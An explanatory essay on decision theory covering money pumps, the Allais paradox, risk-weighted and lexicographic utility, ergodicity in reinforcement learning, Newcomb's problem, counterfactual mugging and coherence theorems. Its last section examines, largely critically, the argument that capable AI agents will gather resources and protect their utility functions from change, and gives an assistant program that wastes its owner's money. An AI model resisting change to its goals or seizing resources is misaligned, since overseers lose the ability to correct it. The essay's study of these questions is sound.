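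A candidate who knew about all three offers would do better by stopping after the first, with the assistant post, because they would see that accepting the second leads to paying for the third. To exploit a candidate with foresight, the dean has to ask for the money at the start. The candidate can pay $20 to keep the full professorship for good, or go on. If they go on, they can take the associate post or go on again, to a final choice between the assistant post and the full professorship. They would choose the assistant post at the end, so they would take the associate post just before. Going on at the start therefore leads to the associate post, and the candidate would rather pay the $20, even though they could have had the full professorship for free by going on twice and then choosing it.

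Circular preferences aren't always silly. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may prefer less sugar in each case but still prefer three lumps to one, because that difference is noticeable. None of the three cups is best for this person, since each is worse than another. Gustafsson considers using the uncovered-choice rule instead of choosing the best option. It excludes an option only if the person prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything it beats. The rule allows all three cups, but it excludes a one-lump cup with a surcharge, because the same cup without the surcharge beats it and everything it beats. However, the rule can allow the surcharged cup once the one without the surcharge is no longer available, so the person can still lose money.

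The candidate could also decide in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that. But the candidate would then have to keep the full professorship at the last step despite preferring the assistant post, whereas Patricia's policy only requires her to choose between jobs she doesn't rank. The case for transitivity is therefore much stronger than the case for completeness.

### The Allais choices

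If you prefer an apple to a banana, independence requires you to prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This looks harmless, because on tails the coins pay the same. Many people violate it all the same in Allais's puzzle. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, somebody draws a ball from an urn of 100:

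| | Red (80 balls) | Green (19 balls) | Blue (1 ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| Gamble 2 | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| Gamble 3 | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| Gamble 4 | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, since they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. They also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, because gamble 3 is certain. If U(£0) = 0, preferring gamble 3 means that 0.2 × U(£1000) is more than 0.19 × U(£1200), and preferring gamble 2 means that it is less. No utilities for money can satisfy both inequalities, even if extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. The two choices differ only in what a red ball pays, and in each choice it pays the same whichever gamble they pick.

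Rank-dependent rules allow these preferences by making the weight of an outcome depend on its place in the order from worst to best. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains the version due to the philosopher Lara Buchak, risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it. It multiplies each improvement by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² is cautious and gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. If utility is simply money in thousands of pounds, this agent scores the gambles as follows:

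- Gamble 1: 0.2² × 1 = 0.040
- Gamble 2: 0.19² × 1.2 = 0.043
- Gamble 3: 1
- Gamble 4: 0.99² × 1 + 0.19² × 0.2 = 0.987

It prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 and gamble 3 to gamble 4, just as many people do.

Finance and reinforcement learning also use risk measures such as conditional value at risk, which averages over a fixed share of the worst results. For the worst tenth, it comes to £1000 for gamble 3, £900 for gamble 4 and nothing for gambles 1 and 2. This breaks independence as well, since changing what a red ball pays turns a clear preference into a tie. (Max-min choice, which considers only the worst possible outcome, is the extreme case.)

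Agents that follow such rules can lose money when they learn things in stages. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² owns gamble 3, which is £1000 for certain and which it values at 1. If the ball turns out not to be red, it can swap the £1000 for a 19 in 20 chance of £1200. It would accept, since 0.95² × 1.2 = 1.083. But before the draw, owning gamble 3 and planning to accept the swap is equivalent to owning gamble 4, which it values at only 0.987. It would therefore pay £5 in advance to rule the swap out, leaving it with £995 when it could have had £1000 by refusing the swap. Gustafsson's money pump for independence works this way. The agent could resolve to refuse the swap, but it would then, like the job candidate, have to turn down something it preferred at the time.

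Expected utility can also accommodate the Allais choices if the outcomes include the risk that the agent took. Getting nothing after passing up a certain £1,000 is then a different history from getting nothing when no option was safe. If utility is again money in thousands of pounds, gamble 3 has a higher expected utility than gamble 4 when the first history has a utility below −2.8, which makes it worse than losing £2,800. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* favours this solution because wanting predictability is not incoherent. As with the mother's coin toss, however, some of the gambles needed to measure utility become impossible.

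### Losses that no gain can offset

Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to death, but refuse to run any risk of death for the second bar. Then no gamble between two bars and death is exactly as good as one bar, so this person's preferences violate continuity.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without the continuity axiom, the agent still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares lists lexicographically, by the first entry and, only if there is a tie, by the next. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to decisions made step by step. Its Safety First axiom describes an outcome so bad that any lottery with some chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. If preferences among the safe outcomes satisfy all four of the original axioms, each utility needs only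 two numbers. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding the disaster and, if those are equal, compares ordinary expected utilities.

Another of their axioms, Memorylessness, applies to sequences of events. An event that has already happened must either leave the agent's ranking of what may follow unchanged or end the run, in the sense that nothing afterwards matters. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then has the form

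u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

This resembles a discounted return, except that r(e) is a list of rewards and a matrix, Γ(e), replaces the discount factor. The matrix can let a higher-priority entry affect a lower one but never the reverse. In the paper's example, an agent has four steps to cross a small map. From one square, it goes left because that is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

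Exact ties are common on a map like that but rare on roads. A courier who chose routes by the chance of not killing anyone, and used U1 only to break ties, would therefore hardly ever take deliveries into account, and would give up any number of them for a route that was safer by one in a billion. Gustafsson makes a related point against violations of continuity in general. An agent that violates continuity would pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances. He regards this as almost a money pump, but not quite, since the agent does get something for its money.

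*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* nevertheless defends utilities of this kind, in which some values outweigh any amount of others. A large but finite penalty has most of the same effect. If a death counts as a million late parcels, the back roads' advantage of 0.3 deliveries under U1 justifies an extra risk of death of at most 0.3 in a million. Somebody has to choose the figure of a million, which is uncomfortable, but the lexicographic rule avoids that choice only by giving deliveries no weight against safety.

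### One run or many

An expected utility is an average over many possible runs, but an agent lives through only one. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many runs equals the average over time within a single long run. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue that when the two differ, the expected return is a poor objective for anyone who cares how an individual agent performs.

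In Baumann and colleagues' main example, an agent starts with 100 and bets a share of its wealth on a fair coin each round. It wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. If it stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run it loses about 5% a round. The four possible results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although three of them are losses. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also learned policies that lost money.

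Economists have long had a reply, which is that wealth itself is the wrong utility function here. Suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of its final wealth. Each round then adds the logarithm of that round's multiplier, so the best share s to stake is the one that maximises

½ log(1 + 0.5s) + ½ log(1 − 0.4s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1/4. The results after 100 rounds are very different from those of staking everything:

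| Share staked | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 13,150 | about 0.5 |
| One quarter | about 346 | about 186 |

Staking a quarter of wealth each round also makes wealth grow fastest over a single long run, at about 0.6% a round. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility therefore already does what the objection recommends.

One remedy that Baumann and colleagues describe is close to this reply. An algorithm learns a transformation of the return from data, and the agent then trains on changes in the transformed return. With this addition, PPO learned to win the coin game. The remaining disagreement is about where the transformation comes from. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a utility function represents the agent's preferences and doesn't change when the agent moves to a different game. In the ergodic approach, the function depends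 on the game, with a logarithm where gains multiply and no transformation where they add up.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot, an example that doesn't need a logarithm. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for every time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points on the first trip and the safe route 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so over n trips the direct route has an expected total of 8910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), against 80n for the safe one. The direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route from 23 on. With at least 23 trips ahead, a robot that maximises the expected total over its whole history takes the safe route, but one that considers each trip separately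 wrongly takes the direct route.

The objection does damage one popular defence of expected utility, that people who follow it are almost certain to end up better off in the long run. That claim holds for many independent choices with moderate stakes, but not when a loss reduces what the agent can stake next. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a start-up that repays an investment tenfold with probability 0.2 and otherwise fails. The expected return is 200%, yet an investor who puts everything into such a venture ten times in a row goes bankrupt with a probability above 99.9999%.

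The theorem doesn't rely on that defence, because its probabilities apply to a single run. An agent whose utility was proportional to money would stake everything in the coin game for 100 rounds, even knowing that it had only a 14% chance of finishing ahead. It would be right to do so by its own preferences. Most people would refuse, which is good evidence that their utility is not proportional to money.

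## From scored outcomes to the choice of an act or a policy

The agent in the coin game knew the odds, which is unusual. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have decades of weather records and still have to judge whether they apply to that day. Even if she knows exactly how good it would be to reach the top, turn back or die on the ridge, she also needs a probability for each outcome given each act to decide whether to set out. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use.

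### Savage's states and Jeffrey's propositions

In Savage's theory, a state of the world settles everything that the agent is unsure about and cannot control, and an act f leads to an outcome f(s) in each state s. The expected utility of the act is

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Savage derived the probabilities from preferences. If a courier would rather win a prize if the motorway is clear than win the same prize if it is jammed, the courier must think a clear motorway more likely. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his six axioms determine a single probability function and utilities that are unique up to a change of scale.

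The proof requires preferences between all possible assignments of outcomes to states, and some of these assignments make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. More detailed outcomes make the problem worse. If one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, the proof requires an act that produces this outcome even when the weather is cold.

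The formula also goes wrong if acts affect the states. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and assigns these utilities:

| | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 2 |
| Quit | 9 | 1 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column, so if the columns are the states, Savage's formula favours smoking whatever their probabilities. But if the chance of a long life is 0.6 for smokers and 0.8 for quitters, smoking has an average utility of 6.8 and quitting 7.4. Savage's formula needs states that smoking doesn't influence, such as how the person's body reacts to smoke. To pick such states, a theorist must already know what the agent thinks its acts influence, even though the theory was supposed to derive the agent's beliefs from its preferences.

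Jeffrey's theory avoids this by treating acts as propositions, just like "it will rain". The value of any proposition A is the average utility of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) · U(w)

The figures of 6.8 and 7.4 come from applying this formula to long and short lives instead of single worlds. When the states are independent of the acts, P(s | A) equals P(s), and Jeffrey's formula gives the same result as Savage's.

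V(A) measures how good it would be to learn that A is true. For most acts, it also sensibly measures how good it would be to perform them. The two values can differ when an act is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Its guesses are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Let utility equal dollars:

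| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of each column given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by these values, so an agent that follows it takes one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause, and the agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in the closed box. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is.

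The two calculations use the same four utilities, so two agents can agree on how good every complete outcome is and how reliable the predictor is, and still make opposite choices. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Savage's formula can give either answer, depending on how the states are defined. If the states are "box full" and "box empty", it favours taking both boxes. If they are "the guess is right" and "the guess is wrong", it gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, because the guess has the same 99% chance of being right whichever act the agent chooses. Causal theorists reject the second pair of states because, once the contents are fixed, the agent's own choice makes the guess right or wrong. So probabilistic independence between states and acts isn't enough for them, and they need a view about what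 causes what before they can apply the formula.

People who take one box argue that they nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor had already put the million in the closed box for one-boxers before they chose, and that each of them would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both, whatever was in it.

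Critics of evidential theory can use the smoker's numbers against it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and a short life, so the chances of a long life are still 0.6 for smokers and 0.8 for quitters. Quitting still has the higher evidential value, 7.4 to 6.8, although it wouldn't prolong anyone's life. Defenders of evidential theory answer that a person who has noticed a craving already has evidence of the gene, and learns nothing more about it from smoking. This answer works less well when a predictor may know things about the agent that the agent doesn't.

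### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent can decide each act when the time comes, or choose a whole policy at the start. For an expected utility maximiser this usually makes no difference. If a fair coin decides which of two situations the agent will face, a policy is worth

½ V(heads) + ½ V(tails)

What the policy does after tails normally affects only V(tails), so the best policy at the start does whatever will be best after tails.

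This fails in a case that Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, invented. Omega, a being that predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. In advance, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But suppose that the coin has landed tails, and that the agent hears about the game only then. Paying now loses $100 and gains nothing.

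Normally, the environment responds only to the history so far, but Omega responds to what the agent would do in a history that may never happen. The policy's action after tails therefore affects V(heads) too.

This dispute is separate from Newcomb's problem. According to the entry on the case at LessWrong, an online forum, an agent that follows either causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay after tails. An agent pays if it follows updateless decision theory, which assesses policies from a standpoint before the observation. Both sides generally agree that an agent should commit to paying in advance if it can. Nesov's example is a contract to lose $1,000 for refusing Omega, which would make paying cheaper than refusing after tails.

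One argument for paying is that an agent about to learn the result of the toss should want to be the kind that pays, which means paying when tails comes up. A commenter on the post objected by proposing No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't set p to zero because it has met Omega, since it chooses its policy without using what it has since observed. It has to judge how likely the two beings were beforehand. That requires a starting point from which to judge policies, and the agent's utility function doesn't provide one.

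Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it independently suggested a symmetric version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that pay always end up with $9,900, and agents that refuse get nothing. This is a good reason to consider what one would have done in other circumstances, but it doesn't settle the original case, in which an agent that sees tails and pays ends up poorer than one that refuses.

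### Sticking to a plan

An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a later choice, it still prefers the plan it preferred at the start. Someone who would plan to pay Omega but refuses after the coin lands tails is dynamically inconsistent, as was Ulysses. Before sailing past the sirens, Ulysses most wanted to hear them while unbound and then go home, but he knew that once he heard them he would want to stay.

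The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of handling such a conflict. A naive agent starts on the best plan without asking whether it will follow through, so Ulysses sails unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow, so Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent chooses the best plan and sticks to it, if it can. With Omega, the sophisticated agent signs Nesov's contract and the resolute agent pays without one.

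Ulysses's desires change, whereas the person facing Omega only learns how a coin landed. Hammond's theorem about branching decisions concerns cases of the second kind, in which the agent only learns things. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument. He represents a decision as a tree in which some branch points are choices and others are chance events, with a consequence at the end of every branch. A rule specifies which options are acceptable at each choice. It must meet three conditions:

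- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite tree.
- Consistency: at a choice inside a larger tree, the rule allows the same options as it would if the tree began there.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the rule selects the same lotteries in both, however the trees are arranged.

The Allais gambles show how independence follows. Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is red. If it is, the agent gets nothing. If it isn't, the agent chooses between £1000 and a 19 in 20 chance of £1200. Planning to take the £1000 amounts to gamble 1, and planning to take the chance amounts to gamble 2. By consequentialism, the agent must choose as it would between those two gambles directly. A second tree differs only in that a red ball pays £1000, so the two plans amount to gambles 3 and 4. If the ball isn't red, the agent faces the same remaining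 tree in both cases, so by consistency it must make the same choice. An agent that prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 must then prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, but many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 and gamble 3 to gamble 4.

The three conditions also imply complete and transitive preferences, and adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond regards consistency as almost a tautology, since an agent that has reached a choice faces only the rest of the decision tree. He also accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we count everything relevant as a consequence, and would rather debate what should count as one.

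That concession weakens the argument when outcomes are histories. A history records whether a choice came before or after a draw, so trees arranged differently rarely lead to the same histories. When they don't, consequentialism doesn't require the agent to choose alike in them. To derive independence, we have to assume that the agent doesn't care about the order of choices and draws. The domain also can't be unrestricted if outcomes can include the fact that chance played no part, as with the mother's impossible lottery.

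Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Grilo's summary of the theorem, objected that it concerns only how we can represent an agent's behaviour, and doesn't show that the agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates. Hammond's rule always allows at least one option. If it allows two, the theorem treats them as equally good, but an agent that couldn't compare them and picked one at random would behave the same way. This objection only partly defends Patricia's preferences. If she would accept either job with or without the extra $1,000, but prefers the artist's job with the extra money to the artist's job without it, her choices still violate the theorem's conditions.

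Mark Machina rejected the claim that only the remaining part of the decision tree matters. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argued that a risk the agent has already borne may still affect what the agent wants next, even if the risk came to nothing. An agent with such preferences compares whole plans at each choice, including the branches that chance has closed off.

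The cautious agent with r(p) = p² would have paid £5 to rule out a swap that it expected to accept later. Under Machina's approach, it still compares gamble 3, worth 1, with gamble 4, worth 0.987, after learning that the ball isn't red. It therefore keeps the £1000 as planned and has no reason to pay the £5. If a red ball would have paid nothing, it compares 0.040 with 0.043 and takes the chance of £1200. The agent is dynamically consistent because it carries out its plans in both cases, but it violates Hammond's consistency condition because it chooses differently when the same options lie ahead.

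Hammond names Machina as one of the few critics who have understood the theory. They disagree over whether past risks should affect present choices. It seems reasonable that they should for the mother with one treat, who doesn't toss again once a child has won. It is harder to see why an investor should choose different shares after surviving a dangerous drive to work, and Machina's approach doesn't by itself limit how far back the agent should look. Hammond could also account for the mother's choices by including the toss among the consequences.

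### Valuing propositions without complete worlds

The theories so far place complete outcomes at the ends of the branches and work backwards. Jeffrey's theory does not need complete outcomes. In the version that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped develop, an agent has preferences between propositions, and any proposition can be divided into more specific ones, for instance by adding how a coin would land. A complete world would be a proposition too specific to divide, and Bolker's theorem assumes that no such propositions exist.

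The main axiom is that "A or B", where A and B can't both be true, is neither better than both nor worse than both. Another axiom is less natural, and Jeffrey admitted that it was there because the proof needed it. From these axioms and a few more, Bolker derived probabilities and values, though less precisely than Savage did, because the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

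Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends this framework over a view that he calls reductive utility. On the reductive view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a computable function of worlds. If the agent cares about beauty, the function must then be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent can value propositions about beauty directly, as long as the values fit together. For any propositions E and A,

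U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E)

Demski's main example is a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program computes a utility function if, for any world and any margin of error, it prints a number within that margin and stops. Run such a program on the string of all zeros with a margin of 1. It must print a number close to −10 after reading finitely many digits, say a thousand. If the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, the string begins with the same thousand zeros, so the program prints the same number for a world worth 10. No program can therefore compute this function. (Computable utility functions have to be continuous, and this one isn't.)

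An agent can still put a value on the proposition that somebody presses the button at some time. In Demski's illustration, it begins with a probability of ½ that the press never comes and 2^−(t+1) that it comes on day t, counting from 1. After n days without a press, the expected utility is

20 / (1 + 2ⁿ) − 10

This starts at 0, falls to about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two, and is close to −10 after ten. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, the agent presses it immediately.

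Demski goes further and suggests replacing the utility function with expectations that the agent revises by logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. He acknowledges that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

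The commenter zulupineapple objected that the example uses a bad set of worlds. If only the button matters, two outcomes are enough, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", and a function that gives them 10 and −10 is trivial to compute. For such an agent, these are complete outcomes. Demski replied that the agent sees only one day at a time, so a model with just two possibilities can't represent its observations. That is true, but the agent could use the two outcomes for its utilities and a richer model for its beliefs. The hard part would then be calculating the probability of "never pressed".

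Vanessa Kosoy showed that Jeffrey–Bolker agents can face the same difficulty, so valuing propositions helps with only some beliefs. Suppose a computer program is picked at random on the first day, and somebody presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite run of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program eventually halts, which no algorithm can compute.

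Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs utility functions like this one, partly because they can leave an agent without a best policy. If pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing is worth −10, pressing a day later is always better, so no day is best. Demski answered that he did not want to rule out preferences that people might coherently have, and that an agent without a best policy could aim to limit its losses instead. As for physics, Kosoy argued that a utility function can be about familiar things such as people rather than particles, and that the agent can learn the physics as part of its model of how those things behave.

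Alex Mennen found the Jeffrey–Bolker framework less natural than thinking about possible outcomes and their probabilities, and suspected that it builds in evidential decision theory. Demski replied that the philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, supports the framework, and that anyone with probabilities and a utility function over worlds can convert them into values for propositions by taking the expected utility given each proposition. When zulupineapple pressed him, Demski conceded that the post hadn't made much of a case against utility functions in general. It offers an alternative to one view of them. The button's utility function is well defined, and the objection is only that no program can compute it from a complete description of the world.

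John Wentworth questioned whether an agent has to compute its utility function. A general can see that one move makes victory more likely than another without calculating the chance of winning the war, and someone who finds a $100 bill picks it up without working out how they will spend it. Demski agreed that agents rely on rough estimates like these, but noted that programs such as the Go program AlphaGo learn their estimates from feedback, and that something has to compute the true score to provide that feedback. A game of Go ends with a result that the program can learn from, but the agent could never find out that the button will stay unpressed forever.

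## Whether having a utility function constrains behaviour

An observer usually has to infer what an agent might want from what it does. If the utility function may depend on the agent's whole history, including its actions, the observer can always find one whose expected value the agent's policy maximises, however pointless that policy is.

### A utility function for any policy

Take any policy π that gives a definite action after every finite history, and define

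U_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever the environment does. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better.

Suppose a robot can twitch or keep still, makes one of two observations after each action, and stops after two rounds. It has 16 possible histories. If π is to twitch every time, U_π is 1 on the four histories with two twitches and 0 on the other twelve. Always twitching has an expected utility of 1, however likely each observation is, and a robot that keeps still even once gets 0. (A function that gives every history the same score also makes twitching optimal, but it makes everything else optimal too.)

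Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a slightly different version, which gives the agent 1 at every step where its action matches π. The two versions can rank behaviours differently when actions affect how long the run lasts. If the robot is about to twitch itself off a table, keeping still for one step might let it twitch a hundred times later. Keeping still then gives a higher total in Shah's version, whereas under U_π a single departure from π loses all the utility.

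All of this is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms cover preferences between all pairs of lotteries, including lotteries the agent will never face, and an agent that answered questions about every pair could easily violate them. Watching a policy in operation shows only which of the available lotteries the agent took. Shah adds that if each action leads with certainty to a known history, the axioms require little more than transitivity. A single choice of one history over the others can't violate transitivity.

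### From coherence to goals

Shah's target is an argument about advanced AI that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent much more capable than people will not make choices that people can recognise as self-defeating.
2. Such an agent will therefore look like an expected utility maximiser.
3. Expected utility maximisers pursue goals, so the agent will gather resources and protect its utility function from change.

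Shah accepts that capable agents will look like expected utility maximisers but denies that this shows they pursue goals. Shah's counterexamples include an agent that always chooses the action whose name comes first under the letter A, an agent that follows a randomly filled-in table of actions, and the twitching robot. Each maximises a utility function without pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument from "coherence theorems", the step from avoiding losses to having a utility function.

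Shah answers the natural objection that these agents aren't intelligent: an agent might predict the future very accurately and know how to change it, but never use that knowledge when choosing what to do. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but the argument was supposed to depend only on the agent's intelligence, not on what people would build.

Shah makes a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. This error would result only in a sore toe. A disaster would require an agent pursuing a function that is wrong about something broad, such as whether it matters that people's experiences reflect reality. Shah does expect an agent that contains and maximises an explicit utility function to be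 goal-directed most of the time. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and simple functions tend to produce recognisable goals.

The logic is hard to fault, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls it technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Most replies try to supply that connection by limiting what the utility function may depend on, how complicated it may be, or which agents the argument covers.

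### Scoring only the final state

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) narrows the domain to the state at the final time, so nothing earlier earns any reward. At each time step the agent sees the whole state and takes an action, which may depend on the state and the time. The state and action together determine the next state, with no chance involved.

In this setting, some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same score. Suppose a van can drive each night from any of three depots to any other, but its policy is always to stay where it is, and only its location at the end of the week is scored. A van at depot A could have gone to B or C, so staying is optimal only if A scores at least as high as both. The same holds at B and at C, so all three scores must be equal, and then every policy is optimal.

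The general proof works backwards from the final scores. Let V(s) be the best final score the agent can still reach from state s at a given time. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V among those it can move to next. If the agent moves to x when it could have moved to y, V(x) must be at least V(y). If from another state, at the same time step, it moves to y when it could have moved to x, V(y) must be at least V(x), so the two are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from x and from y must then have equal scores. These equalities can form chains, and if the chains connect every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same score. For any other policy, we can give connected final states the same score and rank the resulting groups by the policy's choices. The policy is then optimal under a scoring that isn't constant.

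The proof depends on there being no rewards along the way. With rewards at every step, a designer could reward each of the policy's own moves so heavily that nothing later mattered, which would repeat the construction from U_π. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that consistency constrains an agent to the extent that it acts now for the sake of the distant future. An agent that violates their condition may still maximise something, but mostly something in the near term. The result holds approximately for policies that are close to optimal, since they must treat the connected states as nearly equal. The proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, because the agent may then want to use the state to store information.

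A commenter on the post showed how much depends on how the states are described. Suppose someone enters a building by the front door or the side door and then chooses prize room A or prize room B. If only the room counts, choosing A after the front door and B after the side door implies that the rooms have equal scores. But if each state also records how the person got there, and walking straight ahead earns a bonus of 3, the same choices can be the best policy, because the two routes to a room now lead to different states. When states contain their full history, as in the earlier case of a final state with an indelible record, no two routes lead to the same state, so any path is the best way to reach the state where it ends.

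The physical state of the world may preserve a record of the route taken to it. According to another comment on Wentworth and Lorell, a preference for never using one's little finger could in principle become a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. No agent could measure or use that information, so in any practical description of states, different routes will sometimes lead to the same state. The theorem therefore still applies to coarse states, but we also need an argument that the agent cares about coarse states. Many people have goals that don't fit this description. Richard Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a book in every one of the next thousand years. A snapshot of the world need not show whether that happened.

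### Descriptions shorter than the behaviour

Another way to exclude U_π is to object that it explains nothing. To write it down, we must first write down π.

If the robot runs for 20 rounds, its policy is a table with an action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far, which comes to 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 entries. If someone filled in the table by tossing coins, the policy almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, and U_π contains the whole table. Seeing the first thousand entries doesn't help predict the next. A chess program also has a reply to an enormous number of positions, but the short description "it tries to win", together with the rules, helps predict its moves in positions that nobody has seen before.

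Comparing the length of the utility function with that of the policy is a better test than simplicity alone. The utility function that rewards the robot for twitching is very short, but it is no shorter than the policy "always twitch", so we may as well describe the policy. The chess program's utility function is far shorter than its policy, because one goal accounts for a great many different moves.

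The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the shortest descriptions of the same goal in the two languages differ by at most that length. In the discussion of the toy theorem, one commenter inferred that all machines anyone could physically build will roughly agree on which goals are natural. Another replied that even a translator of modest size allows very different rankings. The reply seems mathematically right, because a translator of 1,000 bits allows differences of up to 1,000 bits, far more than it takes to state most goals.

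Shah has a different objection to defining goals by how well they predict behaviour. Whether a goal is the best explanation depends on what else the observer knows. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it is trying to do something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function but argues that coherence arguments can still change how likely a behaviour is, without ruling any behaviour out. An agent may also be in conflict with itself even when an outside observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

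Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week, and the owner can't go to the classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it has internal preferences for having a membership, for a better membership and for keeping money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by those preferences and has a reason to change. Its owner and its makers have a similar reason to change it, and programs that waste less may displace it.

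Having a utility function constrains behaviour only if preferences are more than a summary of behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is more likely to drive off later.

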